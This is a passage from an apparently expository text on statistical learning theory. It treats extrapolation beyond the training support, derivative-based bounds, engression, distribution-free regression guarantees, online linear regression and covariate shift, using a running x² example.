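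Christiansen and colleagues therefore restrict how the hidden cause H may act on the inputs X. Some interventions cut the link between H and X, as when a dispatcher assigns addresses at random. Others leave H's influence on X unchanged, as when every trip becomes 2 km longer. They call a set of interventions well behaved if at least one of them cuts the link or if all of them preserve the influence.

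Even if the interventions are well-behaved, no prediction function is guaranteed to do well when they take the inputs outside the training support and f may be any continuous function. Christiansen and colleagues show that, for every prediction function and every number c, some model with the same training distribution gives that function a worst-case risk at least c above the lowest attainable. This generalizes the argument with x² and x² + K(x − 1)², and it holds even if f is known exactly on the support.

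The advertising budget raises a separate difficulty. Suppose everyone knows that f is linear, but g can be any continuous function, and the firm sets the budget to a level it has never tried. Nobody can then say which distances will result. If hidden causes link distance and time, the best line depends on those distances, and every function other than f can do arbitrarily badly. Knowing the form of the relation between X and Y is therefore not always enough. The analyst may also need to know how the outside cause acts on the inputs. (When f itself is the best worst-case choice is a question for "What does an assumed causal structure add?")

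### What is enough for exact extrapolation

The positive result requires a well-behaved set of interventions and training data that determine f on the support. Any two functions in the allowed class that agree on the support must also agree everywhere else. Under these conditions, a single function can come arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case risk. If the interventions act on A, the data must also determine g at the new values of A.

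Many classes of functions meet the second condition, and they lead to different answers. If f must be a quadratic, its values on [0,1] fix it as x², and f(2) = 4. If f must continue along its tangent outside the support, the same values give 2x − 1 above x = 1, and f(2) = 3. The theorem guarantees each answer if the class is right, but the training data cannot be used to determine which class is right. In the running example, the tangent's risk on [1,2] is 1/5, which is well below the least-squares line's 241/180 but 36 times the risk of the best line there.

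Christiansen and colleagues turn the tangent assumption into a method called NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator). It needs an instrument, which is a variable that shifts X, has no connection with the hidden causes and affects Y only through X. The advertising budget could serve. The method represents f over the observed range by a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, and extends it along its tangents at both ends. It chooses the curve that minimises

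$$\text{squared errors} \;+\; \lambda \times (\text{the part of the errors that the instrument predicts})^2 \;+\; \text{a penalty on curvature}.$$

The middle term is included because the errors of the true f come only from hidden causes and noise, so the instrument should not predict them. The method uses the smallest λ at which a statistical test, usually at the 5% level, no longer detects a relation between the errors and the instrument. If the true f belongs to the class and the instrument is informative enough, the worst-case risk approaches the lowest attainable value as the sample grows.

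In simulations with 200 observations each and 100 randomly drawn curves, NILE did better far outside the training range than a flexible instrumental-variable method, which was slightly better inside it. Ordinary regression with the same tangent extension did about as well as NILE when there were no hidden causes, but became more biased as their influence grew. Because all the simulated curves continued as straight lines, the experiments test how well NILE estimates f when the extrapolation assumption is right and are not evidence for the assumption.

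A weaker assumption gives an approximate guarantee. Suppose the slope of f is at most L in absolute value, and every test input is within δ of the support. Two such functions that agree on the support can then differ by at most 2δL at a test input. If all interventions cut the link with H, any allowed function that equals f on the support has a worst-case risk at most 4δ²L² above the lowest attainable. For x² on [0,2], the slope reaches 4, so L = 4. With δ = 1, the bound is 64, which is valid but not very useful because the outputs only range from 0 to 4. With δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.64.

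### Every fitted rule already extrapolates somehow

Even if an analyst makes no explicit assumption about the region outside the support, the choice of method implies one. The least-squares prediction at x = 2 is a weighted average of the training outputs. In the running example, the output at input x has weight 18x − 8, on a scale where equal weighting would give every output a weight of 1. The weight is 10 at x = 1 and −8 at x = 0, so least squares extrapolates by subtracting the outputs at small inputs from those at large ones, which gives a prediction of 1.83.

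Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* that negative weights of this kind often make an estimate depend more on the assumed parametric model. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, use only non-negative weights. A weighted average without negative weights can't exceed the largest training output. In the running example, such a prediction is at most 1, so at x = 2 it misses by at least 3. Neural networks that fit the training data equally well can give quite different predictions outside the training range, depending, for example, on their random starting values.

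### Bounds from derivatives

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2026) replaces these hidden assumptions with an explicit one whose bounds are estimated from the data. The analyst picks an order q and assumes that the q-th derivative of f* stays everywhere within the range it covers on the training support. With q = 1, the slope outside the support stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside it, and with q = 2, the same holds for the rate at which the slope changes.

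Taylor's theorem turns this into bounds. Let m and M be the smallest and largest values of the q-th derivative on the support. For one input, and for a test point x above the training range, every training point x₀ gives

$$T(x_0) + m\,\frac{(x-x_0)^q}{q!} \;\le\; f^*(x) \;\le\; T(x_0) + M\,\frac{(x-x_0)^q}{q!}, \qquad T(x_0)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{q-1} f^{*(\ell)}(x_0)\frac{(x-x_0)^\ell}{\ell!}.$$

The final interval runs from the highest of these lower bounds to the lowest of the upper bounds. On the support, both bounds equal f*, so the method changes nothing where there is no extrapolation. Pfister and Bühlmann also prove that, on a bounded domain, functions satisfying the assumption come arbitrarily close to each bound, so narrowing the interval requires a stronger assumption. Predicting the midpoint of the interval gives the lowest worst-case risk.

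In the running example, the slope of x² runs from 0 to 2 on [0,1]. With q = 1, the training point x₀ = 1 gives the tightest bounds at x = 2. The interval is [1 + 0, 1 + 2] = [1,3], which doesn't contain the true value, 4. The slope keeps rising above x = 1, so the assumption fails as soon as the test inputs leave the training range.

With q = 2 the answer is exact. The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere on [0,1], so m = M = 2, and both bounds at x = 2 equal 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the analyst assumes only that the second derivative lies between −2 and 2, the interval widens to [2,4], and the true value, 4, is its upper endpoint. In the two worlds, this weaker assumption excludes every K above 0, while fixing the second derivative at exactly 2 excludes every K except 0.

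| Assumption above x = 1 | Interval at x = 2 | Contains 4? | Midpoint at x = 2 | Risk of the midpoint rule on [1,2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope between 0 and 2 | [1,3] | no | 2 | 31/30 |
| Slope at most 4 in size | [−3,5] | yes | 1 | 38/15 |
| Second derivative at most 2 in size | [2,4] | yes, at the edge | 3 | 1/5 |
| Second derivative exactly 2 | 4 only | yes | 4 | 0 |

The false assumption in the first row gives a lower risk than the true one in the second. The cap of 4 is correct, but it allows the curve to fall as steeply as it rises, so the midpoint stays at 1. A correct assumption makes the interval valid, but it may be too weak to give a good single prediction.

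The intervals widen at different rates. At a distance d beyond x = 1, the width is 2d if the slope is between 0 and 2, and 2d² if the second derivative is at most 2 in size. The two widths are equal at d = 1. They are 0.2 and 0.02 at d = 0.1, and 6 and 18 at d = 3, so the bound on the second derivative is most useful just outside the support. To judge whether the width matters, Pfister and Bühlmann suggest dividing it by the standard deviation of the noise. If the ratio is above 1, uncertainty about the curve is larger than the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio reaches 1 at d = 0.025 for the slope bound and at about d = 0.16 for the second-derivative bound.

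With several inputs, distance from the data can be a poor guide to how wrong a prediction might be. If delivery time depends on route length but not on the parcel's weight, the weight can be far outside the recorded range without widening the interval.

### Who chooses the order of the derivative?

Pfister and Bühlmann treat q as given. Training data from [0,1] can't determine which q is right, because x² and the curve that continues along its tangent above 1 fit the data equally well. Each assumption is right for only one of these curves, the slope condition for the one with the tangent and a second derivative held at 2 for x².

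An analyst can test a given order q by hiding the edge of the data, for example all inputs above 0.5. On the remaining inputs, the slope of x² lies between 0 and 1, so the condition with q = 1 puts the output at x = 1 between 0.25 and 0.75. The recorded output is 1, so the condition fails. The condition with q = 2 gives exactly 1 and passes. Passing is evidence about the hidden edge, and trusting the condition beyond x = 1 requires believing that the curve won't start to behave differently there.

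Pfister and Bühlmann ran a test of this kind on two data sets, predicting the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area in one and the age of abalone from the size and weight of their shells and bodies in the other. They left out one range of crown areas or shell lengths at a time and aimed for intervals with 80% coverage. Standard intervals fell below that target on some of the omitted ranges. Intervals widened by the derivative bounds did not, but they were somewhat too wide. Pfister and Bühlmann still describe the condition behind the bounds as uncheckable.

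The best basis for choosing the order q is knowledge of what produces the curve. For a stone in free fall, gravity fixes the second derivative of the distance fallen, so q = 2 is the natural choice. For a skydiver, air resistance eventually stops the speed from rising, so a limit on the slope is the better assumption. Data from the first second of each fall look nearly the same, so the choice has to come from physics.

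The limit can also come from outside the data. Suppose a 10 km delivery takes 35 minutes on average. From the speed limit and the worst traffic on the roads beyond, the firm concludes that each further kilometre adds between 1 and 4 minutes. A 15 km delivery then takes between 40 and 55 minutes on average. A dispatcher can judge whether that range per kilometre is plausible, but few people have any opinion about the third derivative of delivery time, so a limit on a high-order derivative is usually hard to defend.

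High orders are also hard to estimate precisely. Suppose the outputs in the running example had noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an analyst had 100 observations. The standard error of the prediction at x = 2 would be about 0.03 for a fitted line, 0.15 for a quadratic, 0.85 for a cubic and 4.9 for a polynomial of degree four. All of these except the line include the true function, x², as a special case, but the more general ones hardly constrain the prediction. Pfister and Bühlmann's estimation procedure handles any order for a single input but only q = 1 for several inputs. That restriction makes computation easier and is not evidence that the slope condition holds.

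Data that look simple can give a false sense of safety. In the earlier example, the output equals x up to 1 and x² above 1. The condition with q = 1 allows only the value 2 at x = 2, but the true value is 4. The interval is as narrow as possible even though the assumption fails badly.

### Noise that reveals the curve beyond the edge

One can make an assumption about where the noise enters instead of limiting a derivative. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2025) measure the uncertainty of extrapolation for a class of functions as the most that two members can differ at distance δ from the support if they agree on the support. This is zero for straight lines, finite if the slope is bounded, and infinite if we know only that the functions never decrease. They show that a strictly increasing or decreasing function can still be recovered some way beyond the support if the noise acts on the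 input before the function does.

The usual model is Y = g(X) + η, with noise added to the output. Every observation is the value of g at a point inside the training range, shifted up or down, so the data contain no information about g outside that range. In the model Y = g(X + η), the noise shifts the input, so an observation recorded at x = 1 may be the value of g at 1.3. This could happen if the firm records the distance to the middle of a postcode area but the van drives to the house.

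Suppose Y = (X + η)², with η uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 0.5, a quarter of the outputs exceed 0.5625, which is also the median output at x = 0.75, so an analyst can conclude that η exceeds 0.25 a quarter of the time. At x = 1, a quarter of the outputs exceed 1.5625, so g(1.25) = 1.5625. Repeating this for every quantile gives g up to 1.5.

Shen and Meinshausen prove a general version of this for noise that is symmetric and independent of the input. If η can be as large as η_max, the data determine g up to η_max beyond the edge of the support, provided g is strictly monotone near the edge. More noise therefore allows extrapolation further out, and unbounded noise in principle determines the whole curve. Beyond the range where the data determine g, a limit on the slope still bounds it. If g increases with a slope of at most 4, the training range alone puts g(2) in [1, 5], and the noise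 in the example narrows this to [2.25, 4.25]. Without noise, as in the original running example, the method gains nothing.

Least squares can't use this, because it estimates only the average output at each input. Engression trains a neural network to simulate the whole distribution of outputs. Its loss function is the average distance between simulated and observed outputs, minus half the average distance between two simulated outputs for the same input. The subtraction rewards spread, which stops the network from always producing the median.

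Shen and Meinshausen used engression to predict nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons in air pollution measurements. They trained on the lowest quarter of the hydrocarbon values and tested on the rest. Engression predicted well for some distance beyond the training range and then diverged moderately. Least-squares networks with the same architecture fitted the training data about equally well, but outside the training range their predictions varied widely from one random start to the next.

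If the noise is added after the function is applied, engression estimates the wrong curve. Shen and Meinshausen work out a case where the true curve is quadratic and the training inputs take only two values. The fit then approaches the straight line through the average outputs at those two inputs. They regard this as a reasonable fallback, since least squares with a quadratic model has no unique solution in that case and its error can be arbitrarily large. The fallback's accuracy depends on the curve. For x² with training inputs at 0.5 and 1, the line gives 2.5 at x = 2, where the true value is 4.

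An analyst can partly check inside the training range whether the noise acts on the input. If it does, the outputs scatter more where the curve is steeper, whereas noise added to the output has the same spread everywhere if it is independent of the input. But two worlds can have the same distribution of outputs at every input up to 1 and differ beyond that. In the first, Y = (X + η)² still holds, while in the second a typical output at x = 1.25 is 10 instead of 1.5625. Engression gives the right answer only in the first world, where the same noise model continues beyond the training range.

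## How close can one get to the best linear rule with no assumption on the inputs?

If the test cases come from the same population as the training data, a method can get close to the best linear rule whatever the distribution of the inputs. The outputs must be bounded, and the rule the method returns can't be linear. A similar guarantee holds without any probability model, for inputs and outputs that arrive in an arbitrary sequence, provided the forecaster learns each output after predicting it.

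### A bound for every input distribution

Mourtada and colleagues assume that, for some number m, the average squared output is at most m² at every input:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2 \mid X = x] \le m^2 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Within this limit, f* can have any shape. Their first method is truncated least squares, which fits a linear rule by least squares and then cuts every prediction to the range from −m to m. For a rule with d coefficients and n observations, they prove that

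$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_P(\hat g)\big] - \min_{\text{linear } g} R_P(g) \;\le\; \frac{8m^2 d}{n+1}.$$

With m = 1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.008. Always predicting zero has a risk of at most m², here 1, so the bound is useful once n is well above 8d.

Unlike the new bound, an older bound by Györfi and co-authors for the same method includes a term equal to seven times the gap between the best linear rule's risk and that of f*. In the running example this term is 7/180, and more data don't reduce it.

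A line has two coefficients and the outputs are at most 1, so the bound for the running example is 16/(n + 1). It falls to 1/180, the risk of the best line, at about 2,900 observations. For large n, the actual excess risk of least squares is about 1/(70n), more than a thousand times smaller than the bound. The bound is this loose because it must also hold for much less favourable input distributions.

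The proof uses a hypothetical sample of n + 1 observations and leaves out each in turn. The leverage h of an observation, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much the fitted value at that point changes when the output there increases by one unit. If the fit without that observation has error e at the point, the full fit has error (1 − h)e there. The full fit has the lowest average squared error of any linear rule on its own sample, so on average the best linear rule can't beat it there. The excess risk is therefore at most the average difference between the squared left-out errors and the squared full-fit errors.

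Truncation keeps this difference small. Since f* lies between −m and m, truncating a prediction to that range never moves it further from f*. After truncation, each difference is at most 2h times a squared error whose expected value is at most 4m². The leverages of all n + 1 observations add up to at most d, so the expected difference, averaged over the observations, is at most 8m²d/(n + 1).

The Forster-Warmuth estimator shrinks unstable predictions instead of truncating them. It multiplies the least-squares prediction at x by (1 − h(x))², where h(x) is the leverage x would have if it were added to the sample. Its expected excess risk is at most 2m²d/n under the same assumption. In the running example with 100 observations, the factor is about 0.98 at x = 0.5 and 0.61 at x = 2. At x = 2, this lowers the prediction from 1.83 to 1.12, further from the true value of 4. This is consistent with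 the guarantee, which concerns inputs drawn from P.

### Why the limit must hold at every input

A limit on the average squared output over the whole population would not be enough. Suppose that in 99% of cases the input and the output are both 0. In the other 1% the input is 1, and the output is 10 in one world and −10 in another. The average squared output is only 1. A sample of 100 observations misses the rare input with probability 0.37, and so gives no information about the sign. Any prediction at the rare input is then off by at least 10 in one of the worlds. This adds at least 1 to the risk, which is no better than always predicting zero. For larger samples, the same argument works with an output of ±√n that occurs once in n cases.

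This example has no noise, and in each world a linear rule (10x or −10x) predicts perfectly. Textbook bounds of the form (noise variance) × d/n would give zero excess risk. Without assumptions on the inputs, m² can't be replaced by the noise variance, because the difficulty comes from large outputs at inputs that the sample may not contain.

In *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026) require only that the average of |Y|^α at each input is bounded for some α between 1 and 2, so the outputs may have infinite variance. Their method sets the largest outputs to zero and then applies the final estimator of Mourtada and colleagues, and it doesn't require knowing α. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the typical error takes four times as much data for α = 2 and eight times as much for α = 1.5. However, they assume that f* is linear, so their result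 doesn't cover a misspecified working model.

### Why the method can't return a linear rule

Without assumptions on the inputs, every method that returns a linear rule fails to compete with the best one, even with a single input and bounded outputs. *The Sample Complexity of Learning Linear Predictors with the Squared Loss* (Shamir, 2014) proves this with a pair of populations, given below in convenient units.

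Suppose the output is always 1 and the working model contains only the rules wx, with no constant term. In world A the input is always 1. In world B it is usually 1, but once in 300 cases it is 100. With probability 0.72, all 100 observations in a sample from world B have input 1, and the method must then choose the same slope as in world A. In world A the best slope is 1, which has no error. In world B, slope 1 predicts 100 at the rare input and has a risk of about 33, while the best slope, 0.039, has a risk of 0.95.

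The best compromise is a slope of about 0.18, which has an excess risk of 0.67 in both worlds, while any other slope does worse in one of them. This is only a little better than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of at most 1, and the advantage disappears as the rare input gets larger. More data don't help, since for any sample size there is a world B with a rarer input.

Truncated least squares avoids this problem. From a sample with only the input 1, it fits a slope of 1 and truncates its prediction at the rare input from 100 to 1. Its risk is then zero in both worlds, so in world B it has lower risk than every linear rule. The truncated prediction is exactly right only because the output is always 1. In general, truncation keeps the error at a rare input from growing with the size of the input.

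Linear outputs fail because the analyst doesn't know how the inputs are distributed. If the analyst knows the average squares and products of the inputs, a linear rule can achieve an expected excess risk of m²d/n, as Mourtada and colleagues note. In the example, the average squared input is 1 in world A and about 34 in world B, so an analyst who knows this average can tell which world the data come from.

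Limiting the inputs and the coefficients also makes linear outputs workable, though not cheap. If inputs have length at most 1, outputs are at most Y in size and coefficient vectors have length at most B, with B at least 2Y, Shamir's lower bound on the excess risk is a constant times

$$\min\Big\{Y^2,\; \frac{B^2 + dY^2}{n},\; \frac{BY}{\sqrt n}\Big\}.$$

With one input, outputs up to 1 and slopes up to 1,000, a method that returns a line needs on the order of a million observations before it is guaranteed to do better than always predicting zero. Ordinary least squares with coefficients limited in this way can do even worse. *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors* (2020) constructs bounded data with d inputs for which the excess risk of constrained least squares is larger than that of a non-linear method by a factor of order √d, roughly 10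 for d = 100.

Requiring a method to return a rule from the working model also limits what it can guarantee under other measures of error. Suppose that f* is 0 everywhere and the model contains two rules. One predicts 1 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest, and the other predicts 0.09 everywhere. Least squares selects the second because its average squared distance from f* is smaller (0.0081 against 0.01), although its average absolute distance is nine times as large. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (Li, Han and Jun, 2026) analyses a method whose average absolute distance from f* is at most three times the best rule's, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. It also proves that no method that must return a member of the model can guarantee a factor below 3 for every distribution.

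### A good average can hide frequent failure

The bounds for truncated least squares and the Forster-Warmuth estimator apply to excess risk averaged over all possible samples. If a method returns linear rules, its excess risk can't be negative, so a small average implies that large values are rare. But a non-linear rule can beat the best linear rule, so large gains on some samples can cancel large losses on others.

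Mourtada and colleagues give an example with one input and no constant. With 100 observations and m = 1, the input and output are both 1 in 99% of cases, and in the rest the input is 10 and the output is 0. The best linear rule has risk 0.497. The risk of truncated least squares depends on how many rare cases the sample contains.

| Rare cases in the sample | Probability | Fitted slope | Risk after truncation | Excess risk |
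|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| 3 or more | 0.08 | 0.24 or less | 0.58 or more | 0.08 or more |

On average the method beats the best linear rule by 0.27. Yet in 8% of samples its excess risk is at least 0.08, which is more often than one might expect from the limit of 8/101 on the average. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. With a million observations and an input of 1,000 that occurs once in a million cases, the probabilities are almost the same and the excess risk in the last row is still at least 0.06, while the bound on the average has fallen to 0.000008. The Forster-Warmuth estimator also fails with a probability that doesn't shrink as n grows.

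The final estimator of Mourtada and colleagues avoids this. It splits the data into three parts and proceeds as follows.

1. It truncates every linear rule at ±m and uses the inputs of the first part to replace these infinitely many rules with a finite list that approximates them.
2. It compares the rules in pairs on the second part and discards those that clearly lose. Each comparison divides the data into blocks, averages the difference in squared error within each block and takes the median of these averages, so a few extreme outputs can't decide the result.
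3. It adds the average of every pair of surviving rules to the list.
4. On the third part, it chooses the rule whose worst comparison with any other is the most favourable.

The averages in step 3 are useful because of an identity for squared error:

$$R\Big(\frac{g+h}{2}\Big) = \frac{R(g)+R(h)}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(X)-h(X))^2\big].$$

If the surviving rules make similar predictions, it matters little which one the method picks. If two of them differ a lot, averaging their predictions gives a risk clearly below the mean of their two risks, which makes up for the greater uncertainty about which rule is best.

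With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of this estimator is at most

$$c\,\frac{m^2\big(d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{n},$$

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. Compared with the bound on the average, the price is the factor log(n/d), which is about 7 for n = 10,000 and d = 10. Going from 90% to 99.9% confidence adds only 4.6 to the bracket, which is already about 70. The user has to supply m and δ, and nobody has an efficient algorithm for the estimator. Tajdini and colleagues list the removal of the logarithm as an open problem.

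### Predictions in an arbitrary sequence

Suppose the courier firm predicts how long each delivery will take and records the actual time before predicting the next. Roads, customers and the mix of addresses change, perhaps in ways that no probability distribution describes. Even then, the firm can do nearly as well over the whole period as the best single linear rule chosen afterwards. The firm's total squared error minus that of a fixed rule is called its regret against that rule.

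The standard method is the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster, which takes its name from its inventors. In round t it goes through these steps.

1. It observes the input x_t.
2. It computes the coefficients

$$\hat u_t = \arg\min_u \Big\{ \sum_{s<t}(y_s-u\cdot x_s)^2 + (u\cdot x_t)^2 + \lambda\|u\|^2 \Big\} = \Big(\lambda I+\sum_{s\le t}x_sx_s'\Big)^{-1}\sum_{s<t}y_sx_s.$$

3. It predicts ŷ_t = û_t·x_t.
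4. It observes the output y_t and adds the pair to its records.

The first term is ordinary least squares on the past. The last term, with a positive λ chosen by the user, discourages large coefficients. The middle term treats the coming output as 0, which pulls the prediction towards zero, especially for unusual inputs. If every input is 1, λ is 1 and the first three outputs are 10, 12 and 14, the next prediction is 36/5 = 7.2, while their average is 12. The pull weakens as records accumulate. The coefficients depend on x_t, so this forecaster isn't a linear rule either.

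For outputs between −B and B, Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Uniform regret bounds over $R^d$ for the sequential linear regression problem*, restate the known guarantee. For every sequence of inputs and outputs and every coefficient vector u,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T (y_t-\hat y_t)^2 - \sum_{t=1}^T (y_t-u\cdot x_t)^2 \;\le\; \lambda\|u\|^2 + B^2\sum_{k=1}^d \ln\Big(1+\frac{\mu_k}{\lambda}\Big).$$

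The μ_k are the eigenvalues of the sum of x_t x_t′ and measure how far the inputs spread in each of d directions. If the inputs are bounded, the μ_k grow at most in proportion to T, so the regret grows at most like dB² ln T and the regret per round goes to zero. The forecaster does not need to know B or T. Gaillard and colleagues also prove that every forecaster has a regret of at least dB²(ln T − 3 − ln d − ln ln T) on some sequence, even if it knows all the inputs in advance.

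The proof tracks L_t, the smallest value of λ‖u‖² plus the squared errors up to round t that any u achieves. A short calculation shows that

$$(y_t-\hat y_t)^2 \le L_t - L_{t-1} + h_t\,y_t^2,$$

where h_t is the leverage of x_t among the inputs so far. Adding up all rounds, the total error is at most L_T plus B² times the sum of the leverages. By definition, L_T is at most λ‖u‖² plus the total error of any fixed u. The leverages add up to at most the sum of logarithms in the bound, because a direction in which the forecaster has already seen large inputs leaves little leverage for later ones. No step uses probability.

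Without the term (u·x_t)², the last piece of the inequality would be h_t times the squared error of the ordinary prediction, which has no limit if x_t is far from the earlier inputs. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains the term differently. Once x_t is known, only the part of the loss that contains y_t is unknown, so the forecaster can account for the rest before it predicts.

### The running example with a shift halfway

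Let the inputs be uniform on [0,1] for the first half of the rounds and on [1,2] for the second, and let the output always be x². Over all rounds the inputs are uniform on [0,2], so the best single line is 2x − 2/3, with an average squared error of 16/180, or about 0.089. For T = 10,000 and λ = 1, the regret bound adds about 0.028, so the forecaster's average squared error is at most about 0.117.

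As the sequence gets longer, the forecaster's average error approaches 16/180.

| Predictions | First half | Second half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line x − 1/6 throughout | 1/180 | 241/180 | 121/180 |
| Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth, long sequence | 1/180 | 31/180 | 16/180 |
| Best single line, 2x − 2/3 | 16/180 | 16/180 | 16/180 |
| Best line for each half | 1/180 | 1/180 | 1/180 |

The forecaster predicts well in the first half. Just after the change, it still uses nearly the old line, and its expected squared error is about 241/180. As it learns, the error falls to about 16/180 by the end. The guarantee limits the total error over many rounds but allows a large error in any one of them, including the first after a shift, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility results for inputs outside the training range.

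### Inputs of unlimited size

The bound gets worse as the inputs or the coefficients u grow. Gaillard and colleagues asked whether some forecaster could have a regret of order dB² ln T that depends on neither. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a regret of order ln T is possible for inputs of any size when there is a single coefficient, but that with two or more, an opponent can force a regret of at least 0.99T with outputs of ±1. Always predicting zero has a regret of at most T for those outputs, so no forecaster does much better than that in the worst case.

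The opponent sets each output by tossing a fair coin, so no forecaster can expect to do better than predicting zero. It places each new input where the rule that best fits the past predicts zero, and makes the input so large that a small change in the rule is enough to match the output. After T rounds, some linear rule fits nearly all the coin tosses. This doesn't work with one coefficient, because a rule wx with w ≠ 0 predicts zero only at x = 0.

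The opponent needs precise control over the inputs. Chen and colleagues assume that, given the earlier inputs, no new input is ever more than C times as likely as under some fixed distribution. They prove a regret of order √(dCT ln(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, however large the inputs are. Their method is the same forecaster with λ = 0, and it doesn't require knowing the fixed distribution. In the running example with a shift halfway, this distribution can be uniform on [0,2], and C is 2.

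### When every linear rule is bad

A forecaster with small regret can still predict badly if no linear rule predicts well. In the second world from the previous section, the output above x = 1 is x² + K(x − 1)², with K = 100. If the inputs move from [0,1] to [1,2] halfway through, the best single line has an average squared error of about 262, and for T = 10,000 the forecaster's is guaranteed only to be at most about 281. Typical errors are then about 16, so the predictions may be useless to someone who needs them to be within 1.

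The firm can at least fit the best line to its past records at any time and see how bad the benchmark has been. Judging the benchmark is much harder with a fixed training sample and a very flexible working model. Müller and colleagues point out that bounding a rule's excess risk from data alone is about as hard as proving that every rule in the model is bad, which is often impossible for such models.

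The usual reply is to give the linear rule more features. A rule that is linear in x and x² can be a curve in x, and the guarantees still apply, with a larger d. In the running example with a shift halfway, adding x² reduces the benchmark error to zero. For T = 10,000, the guaranteed average error falls from 0.117 to 0.039, although the regret term rises from 0.028 to 0.039. If nobody knows which features to add, one can use the first J functions from a sequence whose combinations approximate any reasonable curve. *Forster-Warmuth Counterfactual Regression* (2023) does this with the Forster-Warmuth estimator, which needs weaker conditions on the functions than ordinary least squares. A larger J lowers the benchmark error but raises the estimation error in proportion.

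Another reply is to compete with a rule that changes over time. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) shows why the plain forecaster can't do this. If every input is 1 and the output switches from −1 to 1 halfway, the forecaster predicts roughly the average of all past outputs. Its squared error in the second half starts near 4 and averages about 2, while a rule that switches when the output does makes no error.

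Their solution is to discount the past, multiplying the weight of each old record by a factor γ below 1 in every round. A small γ lets the forecaster adapt quickly but makes its predictions less stable. If the outputs are bounded, then with the right γ the regret against any sequence of linear rules is of the order of d ln T or √(dVT), whichever is larger. V measures how much the rules change, by adding up how much worse each new rule would have done than its predecessor on recent data. Jacobsen and Cutkosky prove that no method can improve on this order, and that a forecaster can learn a suitable γ as it goes.

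In the running example with a shift halfway, the comparison sequence uses x − 1/6 before the shift and 3x − 13/6 after it, and V is about 4/3. For T = 100,000 and the best γ, the bound on the discounted forecaster's average error is about 0.026, compared with 0.092 for the plain forecaster. The discounted forecaster's bound is lower because its benchmark is the comparison sequence, which has an average error of 1/180, while the plain forecaster's benchmark is the best single linear rule, which has an average error of 16/180. However, the discounted forecaster's regret grows like √T instead of ln T, so it has an advantage only in long sequences.

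Recent work combines the two replies. *A hierarchical Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster with discounting for online regression in RKHS* (2025) and *Dynamic Regret for Online Regression in RKHS via Discounted VAW* (2026) apply discounting to large families of non-linear functions and compete with functions that change over time. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction with Applications to Curved Losses* (2026) derives the bound for changing linear rules more simply. All these bounds still depend on V. A comparison rule that changes every round can match every output exactly, but V then usually grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret bound.

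## How much does a nearly correct model lose when the inputs shift?

Until the discussion of classifiers below, "error" means a rule's average squared distance from f*, which leaves out the noise. Suppose the working model is wrong but contains a rule within ε of f* at every input, and the test population differs from the training population only by covariate shift, with density ratio bound C. That rule's error is at most ε² in both populations. But least squares may return a different rule, whose error under Q can be close to Cε² however many records are used. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification and give a method whose error, with enough data, is at most 17ε² for any C.

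### Why least squares can choose the wrong rule

Let f* be 0.5 everywhere, let the training inputs be uniform on [0,1], and let the working model contain two rules. The steady rule predicts 0.55 everywhere, so ε is 0.05 and its error is 0.0025 in every population. The lopsided rule predicts 0.99 on [0, 0.01] and 0.5 elsewhere. Its training error is 0.01 × 0.49², or about 0.0024, slightly less than the steady rule's, so with enough data least squares returns the lopsided rule. If all test inputs fall in [0, 0.01], C is 100 and the lopsided rule's error is 0.24, almost a hundred times the steady rule's.

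In general, the bad rule errs only in a region containing a fraction 1/C of the training inputs. If it is off by just under √C·ε there, its training error is just below ε², but its test error is almost Cε², here 0.25. With unlimited data, no shift can raise the test error of least squares above Cε². Least squares does at least as well in training as the steady rule, so its training error is at most ε², and the shift multiplies that error by at most C. With n records, the bound gains a term of order C/n, because only about n/C of them may resemble the test inputs. This term vanishes as n grows, leaving Cε².

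This is why the assumption requires closeness at every input, not just on average. If the working model contained only the lopsided rule, a method restricted to the model's rules would have to return it.

Some standard methods don't avoid the problem either. If the lopsided rule is off by exactly 0.5 on [0, 0.01], the mixture of the two rules with the lowest training error weights them equally. This mixture is off by 0.275 on the test inputs, a squared error of 0.076. Minimising the largest error instead of the average would select the steady rule if there were no noise. With noise, it can fail even without a shift. If the output is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, this method selects a prediction of 0.5 over the correct average of 0.25, because the largest error is 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

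### Can a linear rule hide its error?

In the running example, suppose the test inputs are uniform on [0.9,1], so C is 10. The error of the least-squares line x − 1/6 rises from 0.0056 in training to 0.0151 on the test inputs. The line x − 1/8 has a maximum error of 1/8 on [0,1], the smallest of any line, so ε is 1/8 and ε² is 0.0156. This line's error falls from 0.0073 in training to 0.0068 on the test inputs.

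The least-squares line's error thus grows by a factor of 2.7, well short of 10. The line is never off by more than 1/6, so under any shift within [0,1] its error is at most 1/36, or 0.028, even if C is a million. That bound is only 1.8 times ε². A straight line that is far from x² at one point is also far from it nearby, so it can't confine its error to a tiny region as the lopsided rule does.

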